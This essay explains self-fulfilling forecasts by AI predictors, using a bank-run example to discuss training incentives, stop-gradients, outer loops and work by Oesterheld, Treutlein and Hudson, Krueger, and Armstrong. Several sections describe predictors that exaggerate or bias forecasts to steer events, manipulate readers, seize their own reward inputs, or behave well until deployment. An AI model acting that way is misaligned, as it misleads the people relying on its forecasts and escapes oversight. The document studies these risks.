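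K29 never learns f, yet its forecasts become well calibrated under smooth checks. After T forecasts, the average discrepancy shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, even if an opponent sees each forecast before choosing the outcome. Perdomo turns this into a single predictor by saving the rule used in each round and picking one of the saved rules at random for each new question. The outcomes then look as if they had been drawn from the forecasts, so an observer could not tell from the record that the forecasts had influenced them. *Defensive forecasting for optimal prediction with expert advice* (Vovk, 2007) shows that the approach can also compete with advisers who change their advice in response to the forecast, as long as the advice varies continuously with it.

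The method needs many similar questions with known outcomes, so it can't help with a single bank or a single election. Calibration also doesn't favour 0.1 over 0.9, since a long series of forecasts at either value would pass. The method can also settle on poor forecasts. In one of Perdomo's examples, the true chance of an event is one percentage point above any forecast of up to 0.5 and one percentage point below any higher forecast. Switching at random between 0.5 and a number just above it, as in the Covid case, passes every smooth check but has an expected squared error of about 0.25. Forecasting 0 every time would have reduced the expected squared error to 0.01, because the event would almost never have happened.

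## Why does training not settle which answer the predictor gives?

The newspaper's predictor might print 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9 for the same bank, depending on the procedure it learned in training. Training does not settle which answer it gives, because training compares models only by their scores, and several different answers can score equally well. Why they score equally well depends on whether the training outcomes are records of the past, events that the forecasts influenced, or text that the predictor wrote.

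### Training on past data

Suppose engineers train the predictor on a thousand banks from the last century. Those banks' depositors never saw its forecasts, so each bank's chance c of a run did not depend on the predictor's answer. The response function is flat, with f(p) = c for every p.

Three different models would all answer c. The first predicts as if nobody will read its forecast. The second looks for a self-consistent answer, and c is the only solution of f(p) = p. The third looks for the forecast with the best expected score, counting its own influence, but here it has no influence and the scoring rule is proper, so it also answers c. All three have the same loss (the score with its sign flipped) on every bank, so more data of this kind won't distinguish between them.

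The models give different forecasts once the newspaper starts publishing them. The model that doesn't account for readers' reactions forecasts 0.5, the chance of a run when no forecast is published. The model that chooses a self-consistent forecast gives 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9. Under the quadratic score, the score-maximising model forecasts 1. Publishing that forecast makes the true chance 0.946, so the forecast is 5.4 percentage points too high, but its expected score is −0.054, which is better than the −0.09 for an accurate forecast of 0.1 or 0.9.

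*Conditioning Predictive Models* makes the equal-loss argument about language models. Historical data contain no case in which the model's own prediction changed the outcome, or should have changed it and didn't, so training on them rewards neither accounting for that influence nor ignoring it. How the model answers a live question therefore depends on how it generalises.

*Underspecification of Oracle AI*, by Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein, who also worked on stop-gradients, applies the same reasoning to other differences between models. A model might treat each forecast separately, which they call myopia, or it might also try to make later questions easier. It might aim to be accurate when it gives the forecast, or to turn out right in the end, in which case it would use any later opportunity to make the forecast come true. A model can't influence past data, so all these models score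 the same on it. When a reader asked why one shouldn't rely on myopia as the default, a co-author replied that they thought it more likely than not, but that no gradient pushes towards it.

Simplicity might break some of these ties. Rubi and Johannes expect honest reporting to be more likely than score-maximising, because both require the model to estimate probabilities, while maximising adds a calculation that makes no difference in training. This seems reasonable, but an honest model could still give more than one answer. In their example, forecasts of 80 per cent and 30 per cent would each come true. A score-maximiser would choose 80 per cent, which is easier to get right, but honesty doesn't favour either forecast, so an honest reporter would need some other tiebreaker.

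The simplest model with broad knowledge probably would not ignore its own influence on events. Using everything it knows about the causes of an event lowers its loss on nearly every question, and once it knows that people read its forecasts, those causes include the forecasts. Gradient descent could therefore produce a model that accounts for its own influence without ever specifically rewarding it for doing so. *Conditioning Predictive Models* adds that the training text probably contains examples of this, since human forecasters sometimes reason about the effects of their own predictions.

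### Training on outcomes that the forecasts influenced

Now suppose the newspaper publishes each forecast, waits to see whether the bank suffers a run, and then updates the predictor. Machine-learning researchers call this online training. It does correct a model that ignores its own influence, because that model's forecasts are wrong. But the correction stops once the model reaches any self-consistent answer.

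To show this for every smooth proper scoring rule at once, let G(p) be the expected score of a forecaster who reports p when the true probability is p. For a proper rule, G is convex, meaning that its curve never drops below any of its tangents. By a theorem of Gneiting and Raftery, the expected score for reporting p when the true probability is q is

S(p, q) = G(p) + G′(p)(q − p).

This is the height, at q, of the tangent that touches G at p. After each forecast, the training software receives the outcome as a plain 0 or 1. It can calculate how the score depends on the forecast, but not how the outcome depended on it, so it holds q fixed. The slope in p is then

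G′(p) + G″(p)(q − p) − G′(p) = G″(p)(q − p).

The outcome really came from f(p), so on average the push on the forecast is

G″(p)(f(p) − p).

For the quadratic score, G(p) = p² − p and G″(p) = 2. For the logarithmic score, G″(p) = 1/(p(1 − p)), which is never less than 4. G″ is positive for both, so the push always points from the forecast towards the true chance and is zero only where they are equal. Another scoring rule of this kind would change how fast the forecast moves, but not the points where it can stop. Oesterheld and colleagues prove the equivalent result for any number of outcomes.

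For the bank run, the expected push under the quadratic score is −0.048 at 0.5 and +0.036 at 0.7. With small steps, a predictor will usually end near 0.1 if it starts below 0.6 and near 0.9 if it starts above 0.6. The expected push is zero at either end, so only an unlikely run of outcomes would make further training move the predictor from one answer to the other.

Luck matters more when the forecast is near 0.6. Suppose the predictor starts at 0.55 and moves 5 per cent of the way towards each outcome, counting a run as 1 and no run as 0. On average, the first step lowers the forecast by only 0.0006, but the actual step either raises it by 0.0225 or lowers it by 0.0275. If the first three banks all suffer runs, which happens about 18 per cent of the time, the forecast rises to 0.614, and the next step will, on average, move it towards 0.9. With smaller steps, the result depends less on luck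 and more on the starting point.

Treutlein and Hudson reach a similar result by measuring regret, which is how much better the best rival forecaster would have done. They let the rival see the predictor's forecasts, but judge both on the outcomes those forecasts produced. Under mild conditions, average regret falls to zero if and only if average prediction error does. This can happen even if the forecasts never converge. A newspaper that alternated between 0.1 and 0.9 forever would have no regret, because each forecast would be accurate on the day it appeared.

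### Training on the predictor's own text

For the market report, where f(p) = p, the expected push is zero for every forecast, and the same holds for whole texts. Let P(x) be the probability that the model gives to a text x. The logarithmic score for that text is ln P(x), and its gradient is ∇P(x)/P(x), where ∇ stands for the slope in each of the model's parameters. If the model draws texts from its own probabilities, each x appears with probability P(x), so the average gradient is

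Σ P(x) · ∇P(x)/P(x) = Σ ∇P(x) = ∇ Σ P(x) = ∇1 = 0.

The last step works because the probabilities of all possible texts add up to 1, whatever the parameters are. So if engineers train a model on its own unedited reports, the training does not push it in any direction on average, whether it writes gloomy reports, cheerful ones or nonsense.

Each report still moves the model a little. For example, a very simple learner might write a gloomy report with probability p, starting at 0.7, and move p a tenth of the way towards 1 after each gloomy report and towards 0 after each cheerful one. After the first report, p is either 0.73 or 0.63, and its average is 0.7 × 0.73 + 0.3 × 0.63 = 0.7, so p has no tendency to rise or fall. But the moves don't cancel in any single run. If p moves a fraction a of the way each time, the average of p(1 − p), which measures how undecided the learner is, shrinks by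 a factor of 1 − a² with each report. This average halves about every 69 reports when a = 0.1, and about every 6,900 when a = 0.01.

The learner therefore ends up at 0 or 1. Because the average over many runs stays at 0.7, it drifts to 1 in 70 per cent of them and to 0 in the other 30 per cent. No feature of the economy, and no preference of the engineers, separates the runs that end in permanent gloom from those that end in permanent cheer. (Language models adjust something closer to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), than the probability itself. A learner of that kind never gets stuck for good, but it spends longer and longer stretches close to 0 or 1.)

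Mathematicians call a process with no expected direction a martingale. The idea is central to research on model collapse, the loss of variety that occurs when each generation of models trains on the previous one's output. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) shows that the accumulating errors form a martingale when the training method is unbiased. *A theoretical basis for model collapse in recursive training* (2025) proves that the process can preserve every average and still collapse with probability 1. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) analyzes a model that predicts counts. Eventually one generation produces a sample of all zeros, the next estimates a rate of zero, and no later generation can recover. Larger samples only delay this, roughly in proportion to their size.

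An editor who occasionally replaces the predictor's report gives training the direction it otherwise lacks, but only a weak one. Suppose the editor writes one report in a hundred, 70 per cent of the editor's reports are gloomy, and the predictor moves its probability of a gloomy report 1 per cent of the way towards each report that appears. In the long run that probability averages 0.7, the only self-consistent answer. But at any moment it is typically about 27 percentage points away from 0.7, because the random movement outweighs the editor's influence. With steps a tenth as large, the typical distance falls to 10 points. So even when a question has a single right answer, training can fail to find it reliably unless the steps are small enough.

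### What a stop-gradient leaves alone

Online training software treats each outcome as fixed, which acts as a stop-gradient. This affects how the parameters change after a forecast, but the computation that produces the forecast can still include any amount of reasoning about readers and their reactions.

Online training even encourages such reasoning. To be accurate about a bank it hasn't seen before, the predictor has to work out how depositors will respond to the published number. A model that ignores their response prints 0.5 and gets corrected. A score-maximising model that prints 1 also gets corrected, since the expected push there is 2 × (0.946 − 1) = −0.108. But a model that finds all three self-consistent answers and picks the one with the best expected score makes accurate forecasts. The expected push on them is therefore zero, and a stop-gradient will not remove the model's preference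 for the best-scoring answer.

The oracle game, as Treutlein and Hudson call it, models this computation as a game between a predictor's forecasting part and its world model. The forecasting part's payoff is S(p, q), where q is the world model's current belief, so its best choice is p = q. The world model's best choice is q = f(p), the true chance once p is public. Both conditions hold only if p = f(p), so every equilibrium is self-consistent.

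For the bank, 0.6 is an equilibrium even though 0.1 and 0.9 score much better. If the forecasting part switched to 0.1 while the world model stayed at 0.6, the expected quadratic score would fall from −0.24 to −0.49. The predictor could reach the better score only if both parts changed together.

The result depends on the two parts choosing at the same time. If the forecasting part goes first and anticipates the world model's reply, it will pick the p with the best value of S(p, f(p)), which for the bank is p = 1. Training on past data can't distinguish the two arrangements, because both answer c when f is flat. Treutlein and Hudson offer the game as a starting point for analysis rather than a finding about real networks, and they say the two parts might merge into one.

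### What breaks the tie

Treutlein and Hudson expect the choice among answers to depend on initialisation and on the details of the search, both in the oracle game and in online training. For a network that forecasts in a single pass, initialisation might mean the first rough estimate its early layers produce. For a model that reasons in writing, it might mean the first number the model writes down. If the model then refines that number by working out how depositors would react, it ends at 0.1 if it started below 0.6 and at 0.9 if it started above.

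Anything that affects the first guess can therefore change the final answer, including the wording of the question. "Will depositors panic?" may suggest a higher chance of panic than "Will the bank get through the month?", even though the forecast for one determines the forecast for the other. For the stock index, refinement would remove such a difference, but for the bank it can turn a small difference in wording into a gap of 80 percentage points between the final answers.

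The order of the search also affects the answer. Rubi and Johannes think a myopic predictor would most likely give the first self-consistent answer it finds or, if it knows of several, the one with the highest expected accuracy. A predictor that tests candidates from 0 upwards would find 0.1 first, while one that starts from 1 and works down would find 0.9 first.

Language models add an element of chance, because they usually draw each piece of text at random from their probabilities. If a forecast of next month's report happens to begin with "Shares fell sharply", the rest of the forecast has to fit that opening. If the predictor later writes the report with this forecast in its input, it may well write a gloomy one. The forecast would then come true because of a random draw that training did not favour.

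The predictor may also have learned habits from human forecasters in its training data. If financial journalists tend to play down the danger of bank runs so as not to start one, a predictor trained on their articles may start from a low estimate of the risk. It would then have learned a policy about which self-fulfilling forecast to publish, although nobody chose that policy. The predictor may also recognise that the author of the text is an AI and rely on what it learned about AI systems in training.

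### Can the choice really escape training?

Training still influences the answer. The first guess, the order of the search and the habits borrowed from journalists all come from the model's weights, the numbers that gradients adjusted during training. The derivations show only that accuracy on a given question provides no reason to prefer one self-consistent forecast to another. The way the model chooses between such forecasts could still be a by-product of training on other questions, where it did affect the score.

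Rubi and Johannes mention that engineers could also train a model to select self-consistent answers with more desirable properties. Suppose the newspaper's predictor has settled at 0.9 and its engineers would prefer the calm answer. During further online training, they subtract 0.05p from the quadratic score, a small penalty for alarming forecasts. The expected push becomes 2(f(p) − p) − 0.05. Between 0.6 and 0.9, the push towards accuracy is at most about 0.044, so the penalty outweighs it and the forecast falls past 0.6 to about 0.06. When the engineers remove the penalty, the forecast settles at 0.1.

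The predictor is now as accurate as it was at 0.9, so no one could tell from its accuracy record that anyone had intervened. For the market report, even the smallest penalty would eventually work, because changing the report doesn't make it less accurate. The same calculation applies to accidental preferences. If the people who rate a model's answers during fine-tuning (further training after the main run) slightly prefer cheerful reports, that could determine what the model writes and therefore what it correctly predicts. These formulas can't show whether fine-tuning on banks would carry over to elections or wars.

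Training can also give the predictor credit for its influence. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that the usual stop-gradient depends on differentiating the score of a single observed outcome. A policy-gradient method, common in reinforcement learning, instead tries different forecasts and makes those that scored well more likely. Each forecast's score then includes its effect on the outcome, so the method increases S(p, f(p)) and can lead the bank's predictor to print 1. Choosing forecasts from a table of the average score each one earned would have the same effect. For self-authored text under the logarithmic score, the expected slope changes from zero to ln(p/(1 − p)), which pushes every probability except one half towards 0 or 1, because the model scores better when it writes more predictable reports.

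This incentive appears when the forecast can affect the event that determines its score. Reinforcement learning alone doesn't create it. If the engineers use reinforcement learning on questions that were settled before the model answered, f is flat again and the model can score well only by being accurate.

The incentive to influence outcomes can also come back through an outer loop, a process that adjusts or selects whole learning systems while gradients train each system from within. The usual example is a search over hyperparameters, which are settings that gradients don't adjust, such as the size of the training step. If the search keeps the settings whose forecasts got the highest total score on live questions, it will favour systems that influence outcomes to their advantage, even if every gradient inside those systems is computed with the outcome held fixed.

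Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested this in a small experiment in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. Their learner predicted two random numbers that each averaged zero, so predicting zero for both gave the best expected score on the current step. But if its prediction for one of them exceeded 0.5, the other stopped varying at the next step and became easy to predict. The learner could therefore get a better score later by making a worse prediction now. With ordinary gradient training, it almost never did this. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often made the worse prediction to get the better later score.

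A second test used a game in which cooperating loses a learner half a point now and gains it a whole point at the next step. The learners were supposed to consider only the current step and so never cooperate, but population-based training again often produced cooperation. Even without an outer loop, Q-learning, a method that estimates the average reward of each action, kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three of five runs, although the researchers had set it to ignore the future. A learner that usually repeats its last action tends to cooperate just after it has cooperated, when rewards are high, so it overestimates the reward of cooperating. A predictor that learned which forecasts tend to come with good scores could make a similar mistake.

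Krueger and colleagues also tried a remedy called context swapping, which moves learners between copies of the environment so that none benefits from changes it made earlier. In the two small tests this nearly eliminated the problem, although with ten learners and very frequent selection they still saw cooperation up to 20 per cent of the time. Context swapping didn't work well in their simulation of a news recommender, where population-based training had made users' interests change faster and further.

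These results show that an outer loop can restore the incentive, but not how often that happens in practice, because the learners were tiny and their environments were built to contain the incentive. They also concern making later predictions easier, not choosing among self-consistent answers to one question. For the bank, selection by live score would favour predictors that print 1 over accurate ones, and would eliminate any that print 0.6. It still wouldn't choose between 0.1 and 0.9, because they have the same expected score.

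A company that runs several predictors and keeps the one with the best record on published forecasts is running an outer loop by hand. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* therefore proposes a training rule, consequence-invariance, that covers developers' choices as well as gradients. The training process may depend only on a fixed dataset and the model's prior assumptions. The predictor's released forecasts may not generate training signals, and the results of releasing them may not influence which predictors the developers build next.

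If developers kept to this rule, it would remove the feedback loops that Krueger and colleagues studied. It would also return the predictor to training on past data, where self-consistent answers have equal loss and training doesn't settle which one the predictor gives. Past data also don't stay free of the predictor's influence for long. *Conditioning Predictive Models* notes that something close to self-reference can enter the data when a model's near predecessor has already affected them. If the newspaper prints 0.9 this year and trains next year's model on this year's banks, the new model will learn from records in which 90 per cent of such banks suffered runs.

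## Is an arbitrary choice of answer safer than an optimised one?

A predictor whose first guess determines whether it ends at 0.1 or 0.9 does not compare how those forecasts would affect the bank. A score-maximiser does, and it outputs the forecast with the best expected score, even if that forecast is inaccurate. Researchers who prefer the arbitrary predictor say that its forecasts are accurate and that it doesn't steer events towards a goal. The first claim has mathematical support. Whether the second is true depends on how the predictor finds its answer and on how bad the self-consistent answers can be.

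### What a score-maximiser prints about the bank

Oesterheld and colleagues use a version of the quadratic score that, for two outcomes, equals 1 − 2(p − y)². It ranks forecasts in the same order as −(p − y)², but a perfect forecast earns 1 instead of 0. On this scale, the bank run looks like this:

| Forecast printed | True chance of a run | Expected score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.081 | 0.838 |
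| 0.031 | 0.082 | 0.844 |
| 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.820 |
| 0.6 | 0.600 | 0.520 |
| 0.9 | 0.900 | 0.820 |
| 1 | 0.946 | 0.892 |

The score-maximiser reports 1 and scores 0.892, whereas either honest answer would have scored 0.82. Exaggerating makes its forecast slightly less accurate, but it also frightens more depositors, which makes the run easier to predict.

Suppose the newspaper's editors forbid any forecast above one half. The best remaining forecast is about 0.031, and the true chance that the bank fails is then about 0.082. The newspaper reports less than half the real risk because a lower number calms depositors, which makes the bank's survival easier to predict.

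The logarithmic score leads to a less extreme forecast. A forecast of 1 would score minus infinity if the bank survived, so a score-maximiser forecasts about 0.973 instead. The true chance of failure is then about 0.937.

### Why exaggeration nearly always pays

The bank has three self-consistent answers, but the same problem arises with the stock index, which has only one, 0.60. A predictor that prints 0.60 will score 0.68 if the index rises and 0.28 if it falls, so it benefits from a rise. Printing 0.61 instead makes a rise 0.3 percentage points more likely, which adds about 0.0012 to the expected score, while the resulting inaccuracy subtracts only about 0.0001. Further exaggeration keeps raising the expected score until the forecast reaches 0.675, where the true chance is 0.6225. The forecast is then wrong by more than five percentage points, and the expected score is 0.0045 higher than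 it would be at 0.60.

The same reasoning works for any smooth proper scoring rule. As before, G(p) is the expected score of an accurate forecast of p. Counting the forecast's influence adds f′(p)G′(p) to the usual push towards accuracy, G″(p)(f(p) − p). The best forecast between 0 and 1 makes the sum zero, so

p − f(p) = f′(p) · G′(p)/G″(p).

An accurate forecast makes the left side zero, so it can be the best forecast only if f′(p) is zero, meaning that a small change in the forecast has no effect, or if G′(p) is zero, which for a symmetric rule happens only at one half. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for a smooth response function drawn at random from a distribution that doesn't concentrate on special cases, with probability 1 no forecast strictly between 0 and 1 is both self-consistent and score-maximising. They prove this for any number of outcomes.

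They also show that every strictly proper rule fails on some question with a single self-consistent answer, even if the forecast's influence is weaker than one for one. Their counterexample has the same form as the market report with an occasional editor. If the editor steps in once in a hundred months, as before, the honest forecast of 0.7 scores 0.58. A predictor that forecasts gloom with certainty, and then writes only gloomy reports, is right 99.7 per cent of the time and scores 0.994.

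### How large the errors get

For the quadratic score, G′(p)/G″(p) is p − ½, so the error is at most half the slope of f. If each point in the forecast moves the truth by 0.3 points, as with the stock index, the forecast can be wrong by at most 15 percentage points. For the logarithmic score, the error is at most about 0.22 times the slope, or under 7 points for the stock index. The forecast can be further from the self-consistent answer than from the truth, because the truth changes with the forecast. If the slope never exceeds some L below 1, the distance to the self-consistent answer is at most the error divided by 1 − L. The paper shows that no comparable guarantee holds without such a limit on the slope.

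In simulations with two outcomes and straight-line response functions, some questions at every slope up to one half produced errors as large as these limits allow. For example, if the slope is one half and the honest answer is 0.51, a score-maximiser using the quadratic score reports 1, and the true probability rises to only 0.755. The worst errors shrink for steeper lines, because f is closer to the diagonal and the forecast can't go beyond 0 or 1.

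Oesterheld and colleagues also generated 1,000 random linear response functions for questions with five outcomes, and 948 of the runs finished. They measured error as the straight-line distance between the list of forecast probabilities and the list of true ones. The average error was 0.100, equivalent to moving about 7 percentage points from one outcome to another. The error was equivalent to moving more than about 5 points in half the runs, and nearly 10 or more in a quarter. But these forecasts were very influential. In an average run, a change in the forecast could move the true probabilities more than half as far, so we can't tell from these figures how large the errors would be for a forecast that few people act on.

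### Can a different scoring rule fix this?

With two outcomes, a scoring rule can keep the error small, but only by penalising mistakes very unevenly. The formula shows that the error is small if G′(p)/G″(p) is small everywhere. Taking G(p) = e^(Kp) makes that ratio 1/K, so K = 100 keeps the error to about one percentage point when the slope is 1. But the penalty for a given mistake then grows exponentially with p, and is about 17 million times larger for a small error near 2/3 than for the same error near 1/2. A model trained this way might learn to forecast well near 2/3 and hardly at all near 1/2. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that any rule with a similarly tight guarantee has penalties for error that vary exponentially.

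With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every response function of a given strength. But when the forecast's influence is weak, the proof shows only that an error of about 0.013 times that strength is unavoidable, so a rule that keeps the error fairly small may still exist.

A rule that makes the forecasts nearly accurate still rewards some outcomes over others. With the exponential rule and K = 100, the newspaper's predictor forecasts about 0.915, and the bank's true chance of failing is about 0.909. Replacing p with 1 − p in the rule would reverse the preference and lead to a forecast near 0.1. But no strictly proper rule makes 0.6 the best of the three self-consistent answers, because G is strictly convex and 0.6 lies between the other two.

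### The case for not optimising

Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that a predictor could be safer if it only ever adjusted its forecast to fit a belief it treated as given. If it reaches a self-consistent answer, its report is accurate, and it didn't choose that answer to make the world more predictable. Accuracy also means that if developers find a question with exactly one self-consistent answer, and that answer is safe, they know what an honest predictor will say. They don't know this with a score-maximiser, as the stock index example shows. Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that a prediction market ends up close to a self-consistent price if every trader has only a small weight in it.

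The benefit of not optimising grows with the number of candidate answers. If the only candidates are 0.1 and 0.9, a search for the best score can't find anything very strange. But suppose a question about the next decade has a million self-consistent answers, and one of them describes a disaster and is also the easiest to predict. A score-maximiser that could find that answer would report it every time, while a predictor that chose uniformly at random would report it about once in a million such questions.

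That comparison assumes that disasters are rare among the self-consistent answers and that the selection doesn't depend on how bad an answer is. It also assumes that people don't ask too many such questions. After a million questions, the random predictor would have a 63 per cent chance of having reported at least one disaster.

Arbitrary selection isn't the same as random selection. If the newspaper's predictor starts from a guess drawn evenly from between 0 and 1 and keeps revising it, it reaches 0.1 in 60 per cent of cases and 0.9 in 40 per cent, and never reaches 0.6. A deployed model's starting guesses would probably not be evenly spread. If a thousand newspapers use copies of one model that tends to start from 0.7, all of them print something near 0.9 and a thousand banks are in trouble. The depositors are no safer than if the model had been optimised for that outcome.

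Treutlein and Hudson warn that a predictor with a stop-gradient may still optimise outcomes to find a fixed point, possibly with bad consequences. If every ordinary forecast of an event would make itself false, a predictor searching for one that comes true may have to consider quite unusual futures. Its answer can then change the world a great deal, even though it isn't selecting for any particular outcome.

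### Accurate answers can be terrible

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong argued in 2019 that self-confirming predictions can be arbitrarily bad. In one of his examples, a donor plans to give a charity £1 million, but will respond to any forecast of the gift by giving one pound less than the forecast. Only a forecast of zero comes true, so an honest predictor forecasts zero and the charity gets nothing. Choosing arbitrarily among the self-consistent answers doesn't help, because there is only one.

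The loss in this example depends on two conditions. The forecast must be exactly self-consistent, although a forecast of £1 million would have been wrong by only a pound, and the donor must ignore the original plan entirely. If the donor instead gives 90 per cent weight to the forecast and 10 per cent to the plan, then takes off a pound, the self-consistent forecast is £999,990. A loss of this kind occurs only if the forecast controls the outcome almost completely over a wide range of values. That is implausible for a stock index, but it is true when the predictor writes the text it is predicting.

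Armstrong's wider concern is that a forecast could lead people to do things they would never have thought of. Through its predictions, an AI that can't act directly could still bring about futures very different from any that would have happened without it. He says this depends on whether such futures are more self-confirming than mundane ones, and on whether the AI can explore them well enough to find the forecasts that produce them. Both are open questions about very capable predictors. He preferred to remove the forecast's influence rather than rely on a harmless choice of answer. In *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* (2019), he concluded that a simple sequence predictor could do this without a utility function.

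*Conditioning Predictive Models* raises a different worry, that a predictor whose only objective is accuracy on the present question still has an incentive to choose a forecast whose outcome is stable and very likely, since that gives the best individual prediction. Highly predictable worlds are not generally good, since dead people, for example, are easier to predict than living ones.

The paper argues that people can't be relied on to prevent a catastrophe by refusing to go along with a forecast of it. A catastrophic forecast could still fulfil itself if it looked good to its readers, and people are poor judges of complicated futures. Sometimes a forecast doesn't have to look good to fulfil itself. If a trusted predictor says that share prices will fall, each investor does better by selling, although all of them would have preferred a rise. The pressure to make a forecast look good depends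 on the predictor. If a forecast only has to be acceptable enough for people to act on it, there is no pressure to make it look better than that.

This is an argument against score-maximisers more than against arbitrary predictors. The paper notes in a footnote that it doesn't assume models will generally maximise accuracy, only that this is plausible and would be dangerous. The argument applies to an arbitrary predictor only if the search happens to favour predictable outcomes. Repeated revision favours stable answers, but a stable answer need not make the outcome predictable. If f is flat around 0.5, a forecast of 0.5 is as stable as possible, but it earns the lowest score that an accurate forecast of a yes-or-no question can earn.

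Heitzig objects to leaving the system any choice. He argues that any rule it uses to pick among self-consistent answers gives it discretion, and a capable system could learn to use that discretion to favour outcomes it prefers, such as more predictable ones. He proposes that the system instead report a set of probabilities determined by a rule set in advance. His objection is strongest for systems that keep learning after people start acting on their forecasts. For a model whose training has ended, the objection also assumes that the model already prefers some outcomes and will use a free choice to pursue them.

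### Could fixed training data produce such a preference?

The LessWrong post *some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist* argues that a predictor could become a consequentialist, meaning a system that pursues its objective like an expected utility maximiser and considers every route to it, including manipulative answers or hacking its own hardware. The post looks for the flaw in each of a series of proposals for avoiding this. For example, if developers reward accurate predictions of a camera's input, the best strategy is to seize the camera and feed it a blank image forever. The most relevant proposal here is to train on a fixed dataset and never act on the model's outputs during training, so that manipulation is never rewarded.

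The post argues that generality leads to consequentialism. Even before a predictor can influence anything, it makes thousands of small decisions a second about which inputs to attend to, which calculations to run first and when to stop thinking. Training has shaped all of these to serve accurate prediction. When the predictor becomes capable enough to see that its answers affect the world, the natural way to generalise is to use that influence to make its predictions accurate too. The author calls this a default assumption and doesn't claim to be sure of it.

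A critic in the comments replied that people make predictors differently, by fitting a model to past observations and extrapolating. If some part of the model began to give worse predictions now to make later ones easier, those predictions would be errors, so the gradient would weaken that part, and nothing in training would strengthen it. The critic suggested judging a model by its loss in the world its forecasts produced, minus the loss of the best possible model in that same world. Making the world easier to predict lowers both losses, so it doesn't improve the model's score.

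The author answered that a model could fill its own input with random noise. No other model could then do better, so the first model's loss by the critic's measure would be zero. The critic thought training would not keep a model in that state. A model whose input was almost all noise could either add more noise or learn to predict what little pattern remained, and a gradient that rewards only current accuracy would favour learning to predict.

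Their main disagreement was about a model that behaves well until it is deployed. The author said that such a model would look the same as a harmless one throughout training, so the gradient couldn't remove it. The critic replied that the same is true of a model that predicts well in training and then crashes, or shows a picture of a paperclip, once people use it. Having the same training loss doesn't make any of these models likely. Also, gradient descent would have to pass through clumsy consequentialists before it reached a perfect one. A clumsy one would sometimes treat a training question as a live one and act to influence the answer, and gradient descent would then correct it.

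That correction would penalise a model for confusion about whether a question is live, whatever the model would do with a live one. For a bank in the old records whose chance of a run was 0.5, an accurate forecast has an expected score of 0.5. A score-maximiser that wrongly thinks depositors will read its forecast prints 1 and has an expected score of 0. An honest predictor that makes the same mistake and prints 0.9 also loses, with an expected score of 0.18. Either model can avoid the penalty by learning to tell from the date whether a question is live.

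The critic has to assume that planning appears while the model still often mixes up old and live questions, and that the gradient then removes the planning as well as the confusion. The author has to assume that the model learns something like "make predictions accurate by any available means", even though "estimate the probability and report it" would have fitted the data just as well. The post gives a reason for expecting this, but the small decisions it describes all improved accuracy on outcomes that were already fixed. The author conceded having no theorem, and neither the author nor the critic cited an experiment.

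The critic's argument about gradients is also weaker against a predictor that only chooses among self-consistent answers, because even training on live questions would not correct that choice. But the point about the paperclip still applies. Someone who expects the predictor to choose between 0.1 and 0.9 based on their effects has to explain why it would prefer some effects to others.

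## What happens when the predictor takes itself, or another AI, to be the author?

If a language model writing a report on the economy assumes the author is an analyst, it predicts what an analyst would write. If it concludes that it is the author, it predicts what it would write itself. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models*, the model may either know that it wrote the text or infer from the text that it is a likely author.

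This invented example shows how such an inference could build up. Suppose this month's figures are weak, and an analyst who saw them would end the report gloomily 70 per cent of the time. The predictor expects reports by AI systems to end gloomily 30 per cent of the time, whatever the figures. It begins 99 per cent sure that an analyst is writing. But its prose differs slightly from an analyst's, so with each sentence it adds, the odds it gives to being the author are multiplied by 1.1. If w is the probability it gives to being the author, its forecast of a gloomy ending is 0.3w + 0.7(1 − w).

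| Sentences so far | Probability that it is the author | Forecast of a gloomy ending |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1% | 0.696 |
| 25 | 10% | 0.661 |
| 50 | 54% | 0.483 |
| 75 | 93% | 0.329 |
| 100 | 99.3% | 0.303 |

Once the predictor is nearly sure that it is the author, almost any ending it predicts will be correct, as with the market report, and the state of the economy hardly affects its forecast. If the figures had been strong, so that an analyst would end gloomily only 10 per cent of the time, the forecast of a gloomy ending after 100 sentences would have been 0.299 instead of 0.303. Both are close to 0.3, the predictor's general estimate of how often AI systems end gloomily.

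Every ending is self-consistent because f(p) = p, but it doesn't follow that the predictor will fall back on its picture of AI systems. That is a claim about how models generalise. The predictor could equally start from the wording of the question or from a random draw. If it solved for a self-consistent answer, even the remaining 0.7 per cent of doubt would bring the forecast back to 0.7, as the occasional editor did, though the penalty for ignoring that doubt would again be tiny.

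### Recognising text and generating it

The inference in the table depends on the multiplier of 1.1. If the predictor's prose were indistinguishable from an analyst's, the multiplier would be 1 and the probability would stay at 1 per cent however long the report became. So the danger arises when a model is better at distinguishing its own text from real-world text than at imitating it.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* expects this to be the usual situation, because some things are easier to check than to produce. Its example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two primes. Suppose a model is continuing a web page that announces the two factors. It can't find the right factors, so it writes plausible wrong ones. Multiplying them exposes the mistake. Someone who had really factored the number would have got it right, so the page must have another kind of author, such as an AI.

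That isn't yet evidence that this particular model wrote the page, since a human hoaxer would get the digits wrong too. The model needs further clues, such as habits of phrasing. The paper also concedes that for some classes of problem, producing an answer is easier than checking one. So its conclusion that recognition is "likely to be structurally easier" is a reasonable guess, and experiments are needed to show how well real models recognize their own output.

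Chat assistants, though, can identify their own turns without having to infer who wrote them, because developers mark those turns in each conversation and the model learns the format in training. An assistant that rereads a forecast it made earlier in the same conversation therefore has good reason to treat it as its own.

### One's own words as evidence, or as an act

A model that fails to recognise its own text makes a different mistake. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) explains it with a game in which one of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens it. A model trained on records of the expert's play then has to choose a box without information about where the prize is. It picks box 1 at random. In every training record, the prize was in whichever box the player opened, so the model predicts with certainty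 that box 1 holds the prize, even though the true probability is still one half.

The expert's choice was evidence about the boxes because the expert knew what was in them. The model's choice is no such evidence. Ortega and colleagues therefore treat it as an intervention, written do(a), which leaves beliefs about earlier causes alone. If θ is the location of the prize and a is the choice, then

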